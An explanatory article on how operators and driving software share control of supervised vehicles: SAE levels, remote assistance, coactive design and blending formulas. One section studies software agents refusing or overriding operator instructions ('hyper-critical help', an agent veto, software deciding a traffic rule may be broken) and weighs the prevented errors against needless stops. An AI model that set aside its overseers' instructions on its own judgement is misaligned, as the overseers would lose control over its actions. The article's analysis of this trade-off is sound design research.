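# Human–agent teaming in supervised vehicles

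## Supervised vehicles, their operators and their software agents

A supervised vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft, boat or other vehicle whose software does much or all of the driving or flying while a person watches it or stays available to help. Human–agent teaming is the study of how that person and that software divide the work, and what each needs to know about the other for that division to work. The *agent* is the software, which perceives its surroundings, chooses among actions and pursues goals without step-by-step instruction. Some agents have a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which stores beliefs about the world, goals and current plans separately. The *operator* is the person, on board or remote, who supervises the agent, advises it or takes over from it. Some companies call their remote staff "agents", but here the word always means software.

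### Three working arrangements

The most familiar arrangement puts the operator in the vehicle. A motorist, for example, lets the agent hold the lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, while watching both the road and the agent and correcting the agent's errors. In more capable cars, the motorist can look away for a while but has to take over when the car sounds an alert. An on-board operator sees the road directly, feels the car start to pull to one side, and can act without a radio link. However, this arrangement requires one person per vehicle, which removes most of the benefit of a driverless taxi.

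In a second arrangement, the operator works from a control centre. The vehicle drives itself until it meets something its software cannot resolve, such as roadworks or an object it cannot classify, then sends the operator a request over a wireless network. The operator looks at the camera images and answers. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, give the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox as examples. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, see remote help as a way to run driverless services with systems that cannot yet handle every traffic situation a human driver can.

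In the third arrangement, one operator is in charge of several unmanned vehicles at once, such as drones or ground robots. Armed forces have long been interested in it, and Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) wrote *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* for the US Army Research Laboratory. This arrangement overlaps with the control centre, since a robotaxi operator also serves many vehicles over a shift. But that operator can mostly wait for requests and treat each as a separate case, while someone running a group of drones has to keep the whole mission in mind and decide which vehicle to attend to next.

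### The driving task and the SAE levels

Most of the vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. Its central term is the *dynamic driving task*, the real-time work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination or departure time. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions. These conditions, such as road type, weather and time of day, make up the system's *operational design domain*. The standard does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it acts only momentarily and does not change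 the driver's role.

Eventually, something fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain. A person or an automated system must then keep driving or bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane or pull out of traffic first.

The SAE levels sort systems largely by who handles which part of this:

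- At Level 0 the person does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver supervises and remains responsible for the rest of the task.
- At Level 3 an ADS performs the whole task within its domain. The person need not watch, but must take over on request. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request.
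- At Level 4 the ADS can reach a minimal risk condition without any human help. Level 5 is the same without the limits of a domain.

An automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can change level during a trip. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what they do. For example, a driver who stops watching a Level 2 system still has the job of watching it. SAE International compares the Level 3 role to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm beforehand.

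The J3016 standard uses "supervise" only for drivers at Levels 1 and 2, and it avoids the term "operator". Research on teaming uses both words more broadly, so a person at a desk who responds to help requests from a Level 4 van is called an operator and is said to supervise it.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A distant operator can help a vehicle in two ways. Under the SAE definitions, *remote assistance* is information or advice that lets a driverless vehicle continue its trip when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over; the operator sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In *remote driving*, the operator performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.

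Many cases fall between these definitions, and Shi and colleagues offer a more precise test. They divide driving software into three stages. In the Sense stage, the software models the surroundings from sensor data and predicts how other road users will move. In the Plan stage, it picks a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed for each part of the path. In the Act stage, a controller follows the plan by working the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator's role depends on which stage processes their input. An operator whose input enters only at Sense or Plan is assisting while the agent drives, and one whose input enters at Act is driving.

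Under remote assistance, the operator and the agent may both contribute to the plan. The agent can check, revise or override the operator's contribution, and only the agent controls the vehicle. Under remote driving, the operator controls the vehicle and usually plans as well, although the vehicle may draw a proposed path on the video image for the operator to follow by hand.

The operator's equipment does not determine whether the operator is assisting the vehicle or driving it. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has stopped for what may be a shadow. The operator turns a steering wheel, or holds it straight, to show how a driver would treat the object. If the vehicle uses the movement only as evidence about whether the object matters, the operator is assisting it.

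Hans and Walter list four forms of assistance: correcting what the agent has perceived, planning a path jointly with it, giving it waypoints, and giving it a complete trajectory. Even a complete trajectory would count as assistance under Shi and colleagues' test, as long as it passes through the planning software rather than straight to the controls.

An operator may tell the vehicle that an area is drivable even though the agent has detected an object there. The agent may then disregard the object, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable outside its domain. Shi and colleagues conclude that the operator must watch continuously in such cases. The agent is still driving, but safety now depends partly on the operator's judgement.

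It is debatable which form suits which job. Hans and Walter favour remote driving for roadworks and other temporary changes because a remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, whereas they say assistance has to begin from a standstill. They expect assistance to work better on a poor network. Their comparison rests on reasoning about trucks on hub-to-hub routes, without an experiment, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving.

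### Supervisory control, sharing and trading

The thinking behind remote operation is much older than driverless cars. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) trace *supervisory control* to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on controlling a distant robot. The operator sets intermediate goals, and the machine pursues each one by itself for a while, which does not require full autonomy. Because the machine makes the fast corrections on the spot, a delay in the link slows the operator's orders but does not make the machine's motion unstable.

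In one example from late-1970s research on undersea work, the operator of a laboratory robot arm wrote a short program to make it grip a nut, give it half a turn and pull. If the arm then measured more than a set force, the nut was still on its bolt and the program repeated. Otherwise, the nut was free. The operator could stop the program with a button or take control immediately by pulling on the control stick.

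*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a scale of *levels of automation* for how much an operator hands over to a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone. The scale applies to single decisions, whereas the SAE levels describe who performs which parts of driving over a stretch of road. One vehicle can therefore operate at several levels of the 1978 scale. For example, it might brake for a pedestrian without asking but leave its lane only with approval. A design has *adjustable autonomy* if the range of decisions left to the agent can change during operation.

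Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control, where person and computer are active at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Later authors have not used the terms consistently. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) and *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) both treat switching between person and machine as one kind of shared control. Abbink and colleagues exclude switching because they require both parties to work in the same cycle of perception and action. The broad usage suits supervised vehicles better because a single trip can involve both simultaneous control and turn-taking. Here, *shared control* means any arrangement in which operator and agent both influence what one vehicle does. It is *blended* when both inputs act on the vehicle at the same moment and *traded* when operator and agent take turns.

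Blending comes in two main forms. In one, software combines the operator's steering command with the agent's, for example as a weighted average. Trading is the extreme case, where all the weight switches from one to the other. In the second form, a motor applies the agent's correction as a force on the steering wheel, which the driver can feel and either yield to or resist. Abbink and colleagues expect blending to help most where conditions can change faster than a person can return to the task. They prefer trading where there is ample time for a handover, because the operator can safely attend to other things between handovers. They concede that solid evidence for blending's advantage over trading was lacking.

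Remote assistance is a borderline case of human–agent teaming. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) describe two people carrying a table while a third calls out "turn around". The carriers share control of the table's movement, which Flemisch and colleagues place at the operational layer. The third person influences the choice of manoeuvre, at the tactical layer, without touching the table. A remote assistant is in much the same position as this third person, but may still have *authority*, the right to the last word on a given decision. Flemisch and colleagues treat authority as a prerequisite for exercising control.

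### From dividing tasks to working as a team

Early work on automation was largely about assigning each task to the person or the machine, whichever did it better. But a divided job still needs coordination. An operator who has handed over the steering has to find out what the agent is doing and be able to change it. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the start. Later work added predictability. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) looked at how people work together and noted how much they rely on tacit agreement and on small signals that a partner is still taking part or has stopped.

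In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) list half a dozen approaches to more team-like cooperation, including supervisory control and adjustable autonomy. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, draw lessons from research on all-human teams. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) argue that research on operators with many vehicles should focus less on how many agents one person can manage and more on how the person and the agents can work well together. Treating an agent as a teammate does not make it an equal, since a team can have someone in charge, and the hard cases in vehicles tend to be about who has that authority.

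### The fallen tree

In a hypothetical case, a Level 4 delivery van with nobody on board is driving along a two-lane country road after a storm when it meets a fallen tree blocking its lane. The other lane is free, but the traffic rules forbid crossing the solid centre line, so the van stops. Getting past involves deciding whether the object really blocks the lane, whether to make an exception to the rule, what path to take, and when to set off, given possible oncoming traffic.

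If the van had a person in the driver's seat and a Level 2 system, that person would already be the driver and would make all these decisions. With a Level 3 system, the agent would issue a request to intervene, and the person would take over and steer around the tree.

With nobody on board, the van has to request help. Under German road law, as Shi and colleagues describe it, a Level 4 vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition when continuing would break a traffic rule, and inform its remote operator. The operator can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed or suggest another. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and may reject it if it would put someone at risk. A remote driver would instead steer the van round the tree directly.

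An operator responsible for ten vans makes the same decisions about the tree, but must first decide whether to attend to this van or another. The van waits in the road until the operator turns to it.

| Arrangement | Who decides to cross the line | Who plans the path | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on board, Level 2 or 3 | Operator | Operator | Operator, after taking over |
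| Remote assistance | Operator, subject to the agent's safety check | Agent, perhaps from the operator's suggestion | Agent |
| Remote driving | Operator | Operator, perhaps along a path the agent proposes | Operator |
| One operator, several vans, with remote assistance | Operator, once free to attend, subject to the agent's safety check | Agent, perhaps from the operator's suggestion | Agent |

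The operator may see an empty road on the video and approve the crossing when the van's sensors have detected a cyclist coming round the bend. Under remote assistance on the German model, the van stays where it is. Under remote driving, the operator has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed, so the van pulls out unless a separate safety function, such as automatic emergency braking, stops it. If the detection is a sensor error, the same safety check leaves the van stuck behind the tree even though the road is clear.

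## What autonomy means in a supervised team and why it matters

The van at the fallen tree can steer, brake and plan a path with nobody on board, but it may not cross the solid line without its operator's approval. Whether that makes it autonomous depends on the definition. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* explains that autonomy in robotics usually means the degree to which a robot runs without continuous supervision or intervention. By that definition, the van is highly autonomous for most of its trip. But the definition covers only how much a person is involved, and an operator also needs to know which decisions the agent is making.

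### Autonomy from whom, and about what

Computer scientists often treat autonomy as one property of an agent among several. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, define an agent as a computer system with four properties:

- *Autonomy*: it operates without the direct intervention of people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- *Social ability*: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
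- *Reactivity*: it perceives its surroundings and responds in time to changes.
- *Pro-activeness*: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals as well as responding to events.

The van shows all four when it drives its round unaided, asks its operator about the tree, brakes for a cyclist and looks for another road so that it can finish its deliveries. A van without social ability might drive just as well, but it would stop at the tree and wait without alerting its operator.

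Wooldridge and Jennings call this the weak notion of agency. Under a stronger notion, designers also describe or build the agent using concepts such as belief and intention. One could describe even a light switch this way, as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes someone wants it, but describing the mechanism is simpler. The full mechanical description of a complex system may be too long to use, so describing it in terms of beliefs and goals becomes a practical way to predict its behaviour. An operator who thinks "the van takes that shadow for a hole" is using this shortcut.

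The four properties do not specify whom the agent is autonomous from. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is a relation. An agent can be autonomous from its physical surroundings, if stimuli do not simply trigger its behaviour, and from other agents. In a commentary published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), Castelfranchi added that an agent is always autonomous *as for* something. It may be independent of a given person in perception but not in planning, or in skill but not in permission. The van is autonomous from its operator in braking and lane position, but dependent on the operator for crossing the line.

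Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* applies the idea to delegation. Delegation is *closed* if the person specifies every action and *open* if the person specifies only a result. "Follow these waypoints round the tree at walking pace" is nearly closed, whereas "get past the tree" is open. Some openness is unavoidable because the person usually lacks the agent's local, up-to-date knowledge. An agent with *executive autonomy* can only carry out a finished plan. One with *planning autonomy* chooses its own plan for a given goal, and one with *goal autonomy* can also find its own goals.

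On this account, an agent's autonomy also grows when the person stops checking the result. An operator who approves a crossing and turns to another van gives the agent more autonomy than one who approves the same crossing and watches it, even if both vans move in exactly the same way.

Being able to act alone is also different from being free to choose. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) takes this distinction from Bradshaw's earlier work. The *descriptive* dimension of autonomy is capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an activity requires. The *prescriptive* dimension is what rules and authority permit. A van blocked by a tree may have the capacity to drive round it but lack permission. A van with mud on its cameras that has been told to use its own judgement has permission but lacks capacity. Better sensors would not get the first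 van past the tree, and the second would become more dangerous if it were given wider permission. Adjustable-autonomy algorithms mostly change permissions during a trip, while capacity changes with the weather, the light and the state of the vehicle.

### What the operator loses, and what can replace it

People who steer a vehicle know what it is about to do because they decide to turn before it turns. When an agent makes that decision, the vehicle's next movement depends on what the software has detected and which goal it is pursuing, and the operator cannot see either directly. The operator still has to decide whether to stop the van, warn the depot or switch to another van, and those choices depend on what the van will do next. Klein and colleagues argue more generally that people in closely interdependent work can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what the others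 will do.

The operator therefore needs another source for the knowledge that came with steering. They need to see what the agent has detected and what it is doing, and to foresee what it will do next. If they foresee a bad outcome, they must also be able to change it. This is the main argument for observability, predictability and directability in supervised vehicles.

The argument applies only to machines that have discretion, since the mere absence of a driver doesn't cause the problem. A lift runs without an attendant, and everyone knows what it will do. Klein and colleagues observe that people quickly entrust tasks to simple, deterministic mechanisms but hesitate with complex agents. They add that if an agent keeps adapting to its operator, it may become harder to predict, which discourages the operator from adapting to it. The argument also applies only while the operator has some decision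 to make. If a van could handle every situation and its operator could not influence it, the operator would need to know little more than its location in case it needed towing.

Klein and colleagues use examples from aviation to show what happens when this information is missing. Flight management systems on airliners have left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When ice builds up on one wing, automation can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The crew may notice only when the automation is close to its limit, then take over too late or unprepared. Pilots cannot easily guess the missing information, because people often work out what a colleague is thinking by asking what they would think themselves, and this does not work well with machines.

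Johnson and colleagues organise the requirements under three headings, and relate them to Klein and colleagues' ten challenges for automation:

- *Observability* means that each party makes relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to the others. It also includes the ability to read their signals. It covers the challenges of revealing status and intentions, interpreting signals and managing attention.
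- *Predictability* means that each party's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when they plan. It covers mutual predictability, adequate models of one's teammates, and the "Basic Compact", an agreement to work together that includes giving notice before dropping out.
- *Directability* means that each party can influence what the others do, and can be influenced in turn, by orders, suggestions or warnings. It covers directability itself and the negotiation of goals.

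The two remaining challenges are collaborative planning, which runs through the whole of coactive design, and controlling the costs of coordination, which Johnson and colleagues do not address directly. These costs matter a good deal to an operator in charge of ten vans, who could easily miss the message about the tree if every van reported every lane change. The aim is therefore only as much observability, predictability and directability as the job requires.

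Timing a request for help is also difficult. The usual solution is an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues warn that in practice such alarms tend to sound too early or too late. A van that requested help whenever its confidence in a detection fell below a set level might do so for every long shadow on a sunny evening.

All three properties apply in both directions. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, an important event appeared on a shared display, but the commander had to telephone to find out whether a particular staff officer had noticed it. A van's agent has a similar problem if it sends its operator a picture of the bend and receives "go" in reply, because the reply does not show whether the operator saw the cyclist.

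### Coactive design and the fallen tree

*Coactive design* is Johnson and colleagues' method for working out which of these provisions a particular team needs. It starts from *interdependence*, the relationships the parties use to manage what they need from each other. Some of these relationships are required because one party lacks a capacity the task demands. For example, the van needs its operator's permission to cross the line. Others are opportunistic, meaning the task could go ahead without them but would go better with them. A warning from the operator about floods further on is one example.

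The main tool is a table in which the designer splits the job into parts, notes the capacities each part requires, and lists the possible teams, with one party as performer and the others in support. Colours show how well each party could fill its role. For the performer, green means it can do the work, yellow that it is less than fully reliable, orange that it has some capacity but not enough, and red that it has none. For a supporter, green means it can improve efficiency, yellow that it can improve reliability, orange that its help is required, and red that it cannot help.

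Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that Terrence Fong built for his 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not reliably tell whether one was passable. When unsure, it sent an image and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The table yields three requirements: the person must be able to see the obstacle, the answer must change what the robot does, and the robot must reliably ask before proceeding.

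The case of the van is similar. The ratings below are illustrative, for a van that performs the manoeuvre with remote assistance.

| Part of the job | Van as performer | Operator in support | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the tree blocks the lane | Yellow | Yellow | Clear images of the tree, and a way to correct the van's classification |
| Permit the crossing | Red | Orange | A request that always precedes the crossing, and a way to approve or reject it |
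| Plan the path | Green | Green | The proposed path drawn on the image, and a way to suggest another |
| Check for oncoming traffic | Yellow | Yellow | The van's detections marked on live video, and a stop command |
| Steer and brake | Green | Red | A dependable controller, and notice before the van moves |

The red rating for permission means that the van lacks a right, not a skill, so no software improvement would turn it green. Fong's robot made its own decision when the operator did not answer in time. The van would break the traffic rule if it did the same, so it has to wait for an answer.

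The method also requires the designer to swap the roles. If the operator drives remotely, steering becomes yellow for the operator because of the delay on the link, and the van can support with emergency braking. The operator then needs to know when the brakes might cut in, which hardly matters to someone who only approves a plan. With ten vans, the designer has to add an earlier step, in which the operator chooses which van to help, and provide some way to compare their urgency.

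Every solution can create new needs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog finds the way, but the person then needs a means of controlling where it leads. Remote assistance solves the problem of the tree, but it makes the van depend on a network connection and on the attention of someone who may be busy.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams qualified to operate a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. The tasks were to walk over rough ground, connect a hose, and climb into a car and drive it. Their team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. On one drive the car left the road and had to reverse. The automatic routine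 for changing gear failed because the jolt had shifted the robot in its seat, but the operator could see the problem and engaged reverse another way.

First place in a competition is weak evidence for a design method because the teams also differed in software and operator skill. The team's experience with the hose is more informative because the team and the robot stayed the same. The team first automated the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of actions, but this kept failing because the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to. The team then let the operator step through the sequence, and later also change, repeat or skip steps. In the competition runs, half of the 50 sequences needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all of them. Johnson and colleagues give no failure rate for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement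 is unknown.

### Whether an agent should be able to refuse

A van that follows every instruction from its operator will also follow the mistaken ones. In Austin, a remote operator's wrong answer contributed to a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus.

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify an agent's help by how closely it follows the instruction. If the operator orders the crossing when the van has detected the cyclist, *literal help* would be to cross at once. *Critical help* achieves the result the operator wanted by a different plan, so the van would wait for the cyclist and then cross. *Overhelp* goes beyond the request, for instance by also reporting the tree to other vans. In *hyper-critical help*, the agent serves an interest the operator overlooked, but disregards the instruction and gives up at least part of its intended result. For example, the van might turn back because it has learned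 that the road ahead is flooded.

They think an agent must be somewhat willing to oppose instructions to be really helpful. But they accept that a more capable and independent agent will obey less promptly and will more often behave in ways the person did not expect. A change that seems sensible to the agent may upset a larger plan. For example, a van that turns back may miss the crew that the operator has sent to meet it.

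An agent also needs grounds for refusing. In his 2012 commentary, Castelfranchi describes "autonomy in believing", which includes having independent sources of information and resisting wrong suggestions. A van that compares the operator's "road clear" with its own radar has this kind of autonomy, but a van with no view round the bend has to rely on what the operator says.

In *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications*, Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues want people to have final decision authority. They also want policies, which are rules that people write in advance and software enforces, to keep robots within permitted limits even when a human makes an error. These aims conflict if the error is the instruction itself. One solution is to let a rule that people made in advance override an order that someone gives in a hurry. People then keep the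 authority, but a vehicle will be stuck whenever the people who wrote the rule failed to foresee the situation.

How much safety a right of refusal adds depends on how often the operator and the agent make the same mistake. Suppose, for example, that when a crossing is unsafe, the agent misjudges it as safe 5% of the time and the operator 2% of the time. A van that follows its operator will make the crossing in 20 of every 1,000 unsafe situations. If the van moves only when both judge the crossing safe, and their errors are independent, it will cross with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or in 1 of every 1,000. The agent's veto therefore stops 95% of the operator's dangerous mistakes, even though the agent is the worse judge.

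Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, though. A remote operator sees the road through the van's cameras, so low sun or a dirty lens can mislead both the operator and the agent. Suppose the agent is wrong in half the cases where the operator is wrong, while its overall error rate stays at 5%. The probability of a joint error is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 10 in 1,000. That is still half the rate without a veto, but ten times the rate with independent errors.

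The veto also causes needless stops. Suppose that, when a crossing is safe, the agent wrongly judges it unsafe 4% of the time and the operator 3%. Following the operator alone produces 30 needless stops per 1,000 safe situations. Requiring both to agree that the crossing is safe produces about 69 if their errors are independent, since 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 ≈ 0.069. If the agent also raises half of the operator's false alarms, it produces 55, because 0.03 + 0.04 − 0.015 = 0.055.

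The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests for help, of which 500 come from unsafe situations.

| Rule | Unsafe crossings | Needless stops | Extra stops per unsafe crossing prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the operator | 10 | 285 | – |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 0.5 | 654 | 39 |
| Both must agree, half of the operator's errors shared | 5 | 523 | 48 |

The last column depends heavily on how rare unsafe situations are. If they produced half of all requests, the veto with independent errors would cause only about two extra stops for each unsafe crossing it prevented. The consequences of a stop also vary. Stopping on an empty country road may mean a few minutes' delay, but stopping on a railway crossing could be more dangerous than moving.

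The calculation also assumes that operators stay equally careful when they know that the van checks their decisions. Johnson and colleagues warn against such assumptions because changing the role of automation can change how everyone else works. If the operator's miss rate rose from 2% to 5% and the agent still made the same error in half of those cases, the van would make 25 unsafe crossings per 1,000 unsafe situations, more than the original 20 without any veto.

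A veto therefore makes most sense where stopping is safe and the agent has evidence that the operator lacks. It will also do less harm if the agent shows why it refused. An operator who sees a box marked "cyclist" around a swinging branch can correct the detection instead of repeating the order. This is a modest form of the goal negotiation that Klein and colleagues call for. But if the operator can always dismiss the box, the veto becomes only a warning, and some of the operator's errors will get through again.

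### Tools or teammates

Some researchers think that designers should not model agents on colleagues at all. In 2022, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that the "teammate" metaphor carries risks, including that people lose control of AI systems (reported in Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*). He also rejected single scales on which more automation means less human control, such as the levels of automation from 1978. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. For example, a van could do all its own driving and still stop immediately on the operator's command.

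Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass raised a different objection in 2007. They compared robots with what people require of human teammates, and argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people might distrust them and reject them from the team.

Some advocates of teaming do invite these objections. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*, by Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, describes humans and machines that behave as "equal team partners". But it also presents teaming as a way to preserve meaningful human control, with agents that explain their choices and accept redirection. The surveillance drones in the paper do not have equal authority, since they refer anomalies to a base commander, who decides what to do next.

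Gao and colleagues keep the idea of a team but insist that people lead it, setting the basic goals and making the critical decisions even with the most capable agents. The definition they cite, from O'Neill and colleagues, requires at least one person and one agent, interdependent roles, and considerable independence in the agent's decisions, but not equal rank. Klein and colleagues were modest about agents from the start, suggesting that one might someday belong to a team the way a young child or a novice can, taking things literally and anticipating little.

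A more practical doubt is whether combining people and agents improves results. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average, people and AI together did not outperform whichever was better alone. The combination did better at creating content than at making decisions, and approving a crossing is a decision. This is a good reason to doubt that a second judge always helps, but it is less relevant to the van at the tree. Under remote assistance, neither party can finish the job alone, because the van lacks permission to proceed and the operator has no driving controls.

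Most of the design requirements are the same whether the van is called a tool or a teammate. In either case, the operator needs to see what it is doing and be able to stop it. A tool can also refuse an instruction, as a lift does when it stays put while its doors are open. The word matters more for what operators expect. Someone who thinks of the van as a colleague may assume that it will notice when they are distracted, or understand why they rejected its last proposal, but a van can drive well without being able to do either.

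## Mathematical models of shared control

When an operator and an agent both steer a vehicle, some rule has to turn their two commands into one. The usual rule for blended control is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_agent

The command that reaches the vehicle, such as a steering angle, is u = (1 − a) × u_human + a × u_agent. Here u_human is the operator's command, u_agent is what the agent would do by itself at that moment, and a is the agent's share of control, from 0 (the operator alone) to 1 (the agent alone). If the operator steers 10 degrees left, the agent steers 4 degrees left and a is 0.25, the wheels turn 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 degrees left. In *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) review driving research that uses this formula, though their weight measures the driver's share. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic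 Environments*, Trautman (2015) explains that the two weights add up to 1 so that the blend is never larger than the larger of the two commands.

A driver who disagrees with the agent has to exaggerate their steering. If the agent steers straight ahead and its weight a is 0.5, a driver who wants a steering angle of 10 degrees must turn the wheel 20 degrees. At a = 0.9, the driver must turn it 100 degrees. Drivers may learn to do this, but if a then drops suddenly from 0.5 to 0, the full 20 degrees reaches the road wheels.

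### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose a vehicle two metres wide is heading for a crate one metre wide in the middle of a broad, empty road. To clear the crate, the centre of the vehicle has to pass more than 1.5 metres to one side of the crate's centre. The operator aims 2 metres to the left and the agent 2 metres to the right. Counting left as negative, the blended line is (1 − a)·(−2) + a·2 = 4a − 2. With equal weights that is 0, the middle of the crate. The vehicle gets past only if a is below 0.125 or above 0.875, so one party must have nearly all the control. (The example uses positions to keep the arithmetic simple, but opposite steering angles cancel in the same way.)

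Trautman's 2015 paper proves that the averaging formula is a special case of a probabilistic model in which the operator has one possible path and the agent's possible paths form a single bell curve around its preferred path. The best compromise is then the weighted average with a = γ/(γ + σ), where the variance σ measures the agent's uncertainty about its path and γ sets how far the agent may stray from the operator's command. The agent therefore gets more weight when it is more certain. At the crate, however, there are two good paths with a bad one between them, and a single bell curve cannot represent that.

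A simple fix is a collision guard that discards unsafe commands from the operator. It would not help at the crate unless it also checked the blended command, since both original commands are safe. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, uses two thought experiments to illustrate a further problem. In the first, a driver looks up from a phone, thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. The guard rightly discards this command. In the second, the driver is trying to merge into heavy traffic and spots a gap, perhaps after eye contact with another driver. The agent rates no gap as safe enough, so the guard discards every attempt to merge and the car stays put.

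A better remedy is to agree on the goal before blending. The agent infers which side the operator wants from the operator's movements, or asks, and then plans its own path on that side. If the operator aims 2 metres left and the agent 1.8 metres left, any weighting of the two gives a safe path. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control in this way, into estimating intent, planning and blending. But if the agent guesses the wrong goal, the original problem returns. Trautman also calls the method statistically unsound because it uses the operator's input twice, first to choose the agent's path and then in the average. The wrong guess seems the more serious problem on a road.

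The other remedy is to choose among whole paths. The agent considers several possible paths for itself and for the operator, scores each pair, and drives its own path from the best pair. A pair's score is the probability of the operator's path, times the probability of the agent's path, times a factor for how well the two agree. In Trautman's model this factor is exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between the paths. With γ = 4, the factor is 1 if both paths pass the crate on the same side, and about 0.135 if they pass on opposite sides, 4 metres apart. Suppose the operator's movements suggest left with probability 0.9, while the agent slightly prefers right.

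| Operator's path | Agent's path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.36 |
| Left | Right | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.135 | 0.07 |
| Right | Right | 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.06 |
| Right | Left | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.135 | 0.01 |

The vehicle goes left, although the agent alone would have gone right. A path through the crate is never a candidate. If the agent then detects a cyclist on the left and lowers the probability of its own left path to 0.01, the left–left score falls to 0.009, and the vehicle passes on the right whatever the operator does.

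Trautman proves that, under the model's probabilities, this method gives the best balance of safety, efficiency and agreement, but accepts that nobody knows the true joint distribution in advance. If the agent mistakes a shadow for a wall, it will give the path across the shadow almost no probability, and an operator who correctly sees a shadow cannot get the vehicle to take that path. Considering every possible path also takes a lot of computation, as *Robot Trajectron V2* points out.

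*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) combines plans expressed in words. The software reduces the agent's path to a label such as "stop" or "turn left" and gives it to a vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, along with three camera images and a description of the driver's steering, pedal use and gaze. The model infers what the driver wants, then picks the driver's plan, the agent's plan or a mixture. In one scenario, an open car door blocks the lane, and the driver steers left across a solid yellow line while traffic approaches. The model treats the crossing as a temporary exception and merges the two plans into a safer one. This resembles the fallen-tree problem, except that here the software itself decides that the rule can be broken.

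In a survey, people agreed with 92% of the system's choices. But the driving took place in a simulator, and the researchers wrote the human's plan in advance for the 40 scenarios behind the survey, so no driver could be surprised by the car's choice and resist it.

### Sharing a steering wheel

In *haptic shared control*, the human and the agent both apply force to the steering wheel. *Cyber Racing Coach*, a 2025 system for teaching racing skills, uses the basic model, in which the sum of the human's and agent's torques determines how the wheel turns. In what Wang and colleagues call *indirect* control, software combines the human's and agent's commands instead, so the driver may turn the wheel one way and see the car do something else without feeling why.

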